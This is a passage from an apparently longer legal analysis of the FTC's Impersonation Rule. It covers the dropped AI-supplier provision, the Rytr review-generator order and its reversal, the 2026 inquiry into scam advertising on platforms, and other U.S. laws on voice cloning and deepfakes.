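- Andreessen Horowitz disputed the claim that the proposal changed no law and cost nothing.
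- TechFreedom raised Section 230 and the knowledge standard.
- The Abundance Institute challenged the evidence that suppliers were passing on false representations.

The FTC had to interpret two of these objections. SIIA had questioned the cost of "the proposed rule" in general, and the passage that Andreessen Horowitz disputed also mentioned the impersonation of individuals. Because both organizations supported § 461.4, the FTC reasoned that their objections must be about the supplier provision.

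Some of the proposed disputes were legal questions, such as whether Section 230 covers AI tools. But compliance costs were a factual question, and the FTC would have had trouble explaining why they were not in dispute. CTA had also asked to cross-examine witnesses. Dropping § 461.5 let the FTC avoid cross-examination and schedule a short hearing, to be held three days before a new administration took office. The FTC may well have dropped the provision for lack of time, but it did not say so.

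### The Rytr case

The majority still supported the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine. On December 16, 2024, it gave final approval to an order against Rytr, a company that sold AI writing tools, based partly on that theory. The FTC brought the case under Section 5, and it did not involve impersonation of governments or businesses, but it raised the same question about tools with both honest and dishonest uses.

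Rytr offered more than 40 tools for writing text such as emails and song lyrics, at up to $29 a month for unlimited text. One of them drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these drafts included specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would almost certainly be posting falsehoods. According to its complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. The commissioners voted 3-2 to bring the case, as the National Law Review reported, and the order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

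The FTC's theory was stronger against Rytr in one respect than it would be against an ordinary voice-cloning tool, because Rytr's tool allegedly produced made-up facts, while a voice-cloning tool speaks only the words the user types. But the FTC did not identify any review that anyone had posted.

Ferguson dissented on that ground among others. He argued that the majority's theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, and compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax recorder, which the Supreme Court had declined to treat as unlawful merely because some owners used it to infringe copyright. He said he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, put more weight on the fact that Rytr itself had not misrepresented anything, since users chose the tone of a draft and decided whether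 to edit or post it. Strictly requiring a misrepresentation by the supplier would protect nearly every general-purpose AI tool.

The industry connected the Rytr case to § 461.5. SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry. Paul Lekas of SIIA contrasted the case with Khan's own example for the supplier provision, which involved an AI tool designed to deceive. He wrote that Rytr appeared to be the first case in which the FTC had used the doctrine against a product with both lawful and unlawful uses. *Waltham Watch* suggests he was right only if a trademark license doesn't count as such a product.

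The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Ferguson was by then chairman, the vote was 2-0, and Rytr consented. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action Plan* describes setting aside the order as the FTC's first action to carry out that instruction. In the FTC's press release, Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, objected to "condemning a technology or service simply because it potentially could be used" to do harm.

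The legal reasoning was less favorable to the industry than the result. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply: a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has "reason to know" that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The commissioners found that high usage figures were not enough and faulted the complaint for never alleging that Rytr had "actual or constructive knowledge" of any such violation.

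TechNet had told the FTC that the doctrine requires more than reason to know. A commission determined to remove burdens on AI companies still kept the reason-to-know standard. Under that commission's reasoning, the voice-cloning vendor with forty anonymous complaints would probably not be liable, but the one that renewed the account named in the bank's report could already be liable under Section 5. Without § 461.5, though, redress for the grandmother would have to come through the longer route.

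## What happened to the proposal after January 2025

The FTC appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the provision on impersonating individuals. Nearly two years after the January 2025 hearing, the Impersonation Rule still covers only impersonation of governments and businesses, so it does not apply to a scammer who clones a grandson's voice.

The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 includes the Impersonation Rule among the agency's current rulemakings. The FTC labels its car dealer rule a withdrawal and its noncompete ban a removal on the same list, but gives the Impersonation Rule neither label. It doesn't specify which amendment the entry covers. A routine review is unlikely, since the FTC reviews its rules every ten years and this one took effect in 2024. The entry could refer to the individuals provision, to the FTC's September 2026 inquiry into advertising platforms,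 or to both. In November 2026, the FTC's list of its announcements on impostor scams included that inquiry but no final rule on individuals.

The FTC has taken comments and held a hearing on the individuals provision, so it could now vote on a final text and publish the required findings with it. The vote on the original rule came nine months after its 2023 hearing. More than 22 months have already passed since the hearing on the individuals provision.

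The change of leadership probably explains much of the delay. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days after the hearing, and in March 2025 the president dismissed the other two commissioners who had voted for the proposal. Ferguson's objections in the Rytr case concerned toolmakers, not impostors, and his FTC has kept suing impostors under the existing rule. He may not object to the provision but not consider it a priority. The White House has also discouraged new rules. The FTC prepared its agenda under guidelines that refer to Executive Order 14192, which directs agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one.

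### The petition to add a knowledge requirement

While the FTC was preparing for the hearing, a group called the Central Office of Reform and Efficiency asked it to narrow its existing rule. In its *Emergency Petition for Rulemaking* (2024), filed on December 30, the group asked the FTC to clarify terms the group considered vague and to prohibit impersonation only when someone did it "knowingly".

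The FTC published the petition in January 2025 and took comments until February 28. Publication doesn't imply support, since the FTC routinely publishes petitions from members of the public, including a later one about penny auctions. The headline of PolicyRisk's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* may therefore mislead by suggesting that the agency itself was considering the change. The FTC does not appear to have granted or denied the January petition.

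Adding "knowingly" would have mattered mainly for redress, because civil penalties already require proof of knowledge. Under the current rule, a marketing firm that sends letters claiming an affiliation with the Department of Education could owe refunds even if it believed its client's assurance that the affiliation was real. With "knowingly" in the text, the FTC would first have to prove that the firm knew the claim was false. Most impostors do know, but having to prove it would remove part of the advantage the FTC gained by writing a rule. The FTC had rejected a similar request from M3AAWG less than a year earlier.

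### What the click-to-cancel decision means for the proposal

If the FTC finalizes the individuals provision, it will have to avoid the mistake that led a court to strike down another of its rules. In October 2024 it adopted the "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. This too was an amendment to an existing trade regulation rule, the Negative Option Rule of 1973. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the amendment down in *Custom Communications v. FTC* in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect.

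The court objected that the FTC had not prepared a preliminary regulatory analysis. It did not decide whether the FTC could regulate subscriptions in this way. Section 22 of the FTC Act requires the agency to prepare a preliminary analysis when it proposes certain rules and a final one when it adopts them. The preliminary analysis must describe reasonable alternatives and the expected benefits and harms of each, so that the public can comment on them. An amendment requires these analyses only if the FTC estimates an annual effect on the national economy of at least $100 million, or expects a substantial change in certain prices or some other significant impact.

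The FTC had estimated that click-to-cancel would fall below the threshold, so it skipped the preliminary analysis. Trade groups disputed the estimate, and the judge at the informal hearing agreed. She found that the cost would exceed $100 million unless each of about 106,000 businesses needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help. The FTC then published a final analysis with the finished rule. The Eighth Circuit held that this was too late, because businesses had lost their chance to argue for cheaper alternatives while the FTC could still change the rule. The court was also concerned that the agency could avoid the requirement in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

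Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the decision restored the 1973 rule, which covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance. In March 2026 the FTC started again with an advance notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). It had begun the process in 2019 but had to return to the first stage because it had omitted an analysis.

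A proposal that supposedly costs nothing is vulnerable to the same argument if someone can show that the estimate was wrong. The supplier provision was very vulnerable because several trade groups had disputed the FTC's figure and could point to obvious compliance costs. The FTC removed most of the risk by setting that provision aside. A lawsuit over the ban on impersonating individuals seems unlikely, since honest people don't need a compliance program to follow it and the main technology trade groups supported it.

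Some risk remains, because Section 22 refers to an economic "effect" and not just to costs. If the FTC claimed that its rule would prevent even a tenth of the almost $1 billion in romance scam losses reported each year, an opponent could say that the agency had predicted an effect of about $100 million. Whether prevented theft counts toward the threshold is debatable. The FTC could largely settle the matter by publishing a preliminary analysis and inviting comments on it, even if it thinks the law doesn't require one. Courts may set aside a rule if the agency prepared no analysis, but the statute doesn't let them review the quality of an analysis, so the protection would justify a few months' delay.

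### The 2026 inquiry into advertising platforms

On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering another change to the Impersonation Rule, this time aimed at the online platforms that show people scam advertisements. It published an advance notice in the Federal Register (document 2026-20143) and took comments until November 30.

The FTC's complaint concerns ad optimization, the software that selects who sees an advertisement. An advertiser usually tells the platform what result it wants, such as a purchase or a completed form. The platform shows the advertisement to some users, identifies which kinds of people respond, and then shows it to more people like them. Suppose an impostor advertises a fake Medicare refund and asks for completed forms. If the first people to respond are retired and live alone, the platform may show the advertisement to more retired people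 who live alone. The platform can do this without knowing that the refund is fake, and it earns money from the advertisement regardless.

MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the advance notice as saying that search engines, social media and other digital marketplaces have "amplified" impersonation scams. The FTC wrote that these platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes a sharper version, that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", and reports that the scammers take in billions.

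The FTC asked whether it should update the rule or take other action against these practices. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) notes that the announcement included no specific changes. McDermott's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (2026) describes the possible result as new requirements for platforms whose advertising systems help scams reach consumers. The FTC has not proposed a rule, despite that headline. After the similar notice on subscriptions, Inside Privacy (2026) explained that the agency could propose a rule or specific amendments, or take no further action.

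The complaint about revenue and risk fits best with Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which has played little part in the rule so far. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC would not have to show that a platform made or passed on a false statement, the issue behind the main legal objection to the supplier provision. It would have to address the benefits, though, because the same software helps a small shoe shop find customers. It would have a better chance against a narrower practice, such as continuing to optimize an advertiser's ads after credible reports of fraud. The FTC could also rely on means and instrumentalities, but that would reopen the argument over what a supplier must know.

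The new inquiry does not seem meant to revive the individuals provision. The FTC's headline mentions only impersonation of governments and businesses. PolicyRisk's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*, which also summarizes this notice, describes its subject as fake websites and accounts that pretend to be the government or real businesses. None of these descriptions of the notice mentions the 2024 proposal or presents AI as the reason for acting.

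That limit would matter a good deal in advertising. A deepfake video of a news anchor praising a fake investment might fall under the existing rule if it carried the broadcaster's logo. Without the logo, it might impersonate only the anchor. A platform rule based on the current text could require action against the first video but not the second.

### From the toolmaker to the distributor

The FTC had been turning its attention to the platforms for some months. Mufarrige, its consumer protection director, named Google and Meta in an interview with the Atlanta station WSB-TV and said of the platforms, "we just don't think that they're doing enough". In August 2026 Ferguson told a conference in Colorado that social media companies could face lawsuits and civil penalties if they facilitated scams by "burying their head in the sand". He said the FTC had been working with the companies on the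 problem, but "it ain't getting fixed" (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*).

This is surprisingly close to the reasoning behind the 2024 supplier provision. A platform that ignores signs of fraud is much like the voice-cloning vendor that never reads its complaints. Ferguson's threat of penalties also suggests that a new rule would be useful, because the existing one doesn't normally apply to a platform that runs someone else's advertisement.

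However, a distributor is usually in a better position to stop a scam than a toolmaker. The voice-cloning vendor has the script but may not know who will receive the recording. An advertising platform has the finished advertisement, the advertiser's payment details and viewers' complaints. It also chooses the audience and can stop the scam by taking the advertisement down. This makes a duty to act easier to justify, and Ferguson's position more consistent than it first appears. A platform that keeps taking money from an advertiser it has reason to think is a scammer is closer to the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* than to Rytr.

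The two approaches would also cover different scams. A rule for platforms would not reach phone calls that use a cloned voice, because they involve no advertisement. The supplier provision could have covered both the vendor that made the clone and the platform that ran an advertisement containing it. By focusing on advertising, the FTC has chosen a narrower problem with richer and more visible defendants.

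Section 230 would be a serious obstacle. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred negligence and unfair-competition claims from victims of scam advertisements on Facebook, but not claims that Meta had broken its own promises to users. That year, a federal district court in California allowed Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, to pursue Meta over advertisements that used his likeness to promote fake investments. The court thought Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the content. The FTC would probably argue that it was regulating the platform's choice of audience rather than the advertiser's words, but courts have often treated recommending content as part of publishing it.

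A platform rule would also need the analysis that the FTC left out of its click-to-cancel rule. Google and Meta earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from advertising, and checking every advertiser's identity could easily cost the industry more than $100 million. If the inquiry moves at the pace of the original rulemaking, a final rule would arrive around the end of 2028.

### Comments on the advance notice

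The National Consumers League asked the FTC to make the rule broader than the notice suggests. According to the headline of its November 30 comment, as carried by Targeted News Service, the League urged the agency to cover "all scam impersonations" and hold platforms accountable. The two requests belong together because, if the FTC adopted the individuals provision before writing duties for platforms, it could apply those duties to advertisements that use a celebrity's face as well as those that use a bank's logo.

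The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents app developers, asked for liability based on knowledge and for a safe harbor, according to Targeted News Service. A safe harbor protects companies that take specified steps, such as verifying advertisers and responding promptly to complaints. It could address the concern raised in 2024 that small firms can't tell how much checking is enough. How much it helped consumers would depend on the steps required, since a large platform could meet weak requirements and still profit from scams. Basing liability on knowledge also leaves the old dispute unresolved, because if "knowledge" includes reason to know, the association is asking for something close to the standard that much of the industry opposed in 2024.

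### Other laws that cover AI impersonation

Fraud by telephone or internet is already a federal crime, whoever the scammer pretends to be. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission also ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller generally needs the recipient's consent to use one, and recipients can sue for $500 or more per call. The ruling probably covers a scam call that imitates a grandson's voice, but it doesn't cover video, social media or advertisements, and the right to sue is little use when nobody can find the caller. The ruling is also easier to challenge since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that district courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Act.

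The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, covers sexual deepfakes, which the individuals provision would normally leave out. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement. The act does not cover non-intimate deepfakes used to solicit money. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

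State laws cover more, but unevenly. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a crime to create or distribute a digital forgery with intent to defraud or injure. That fits the grandson call well, though state prosecutors still have to find the caller. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice and can make a company liable for software whose primary purpose is to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. A general-purpose voice-cloning tool would probably not meet that test. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers they knowingly use. That law covers some of the virtual influencers that the word "fictitious" might have brought under the FTC's rule, but it applies only to advertisements, so it would not help someone deceived by a fake lover who asks for money in a private message.
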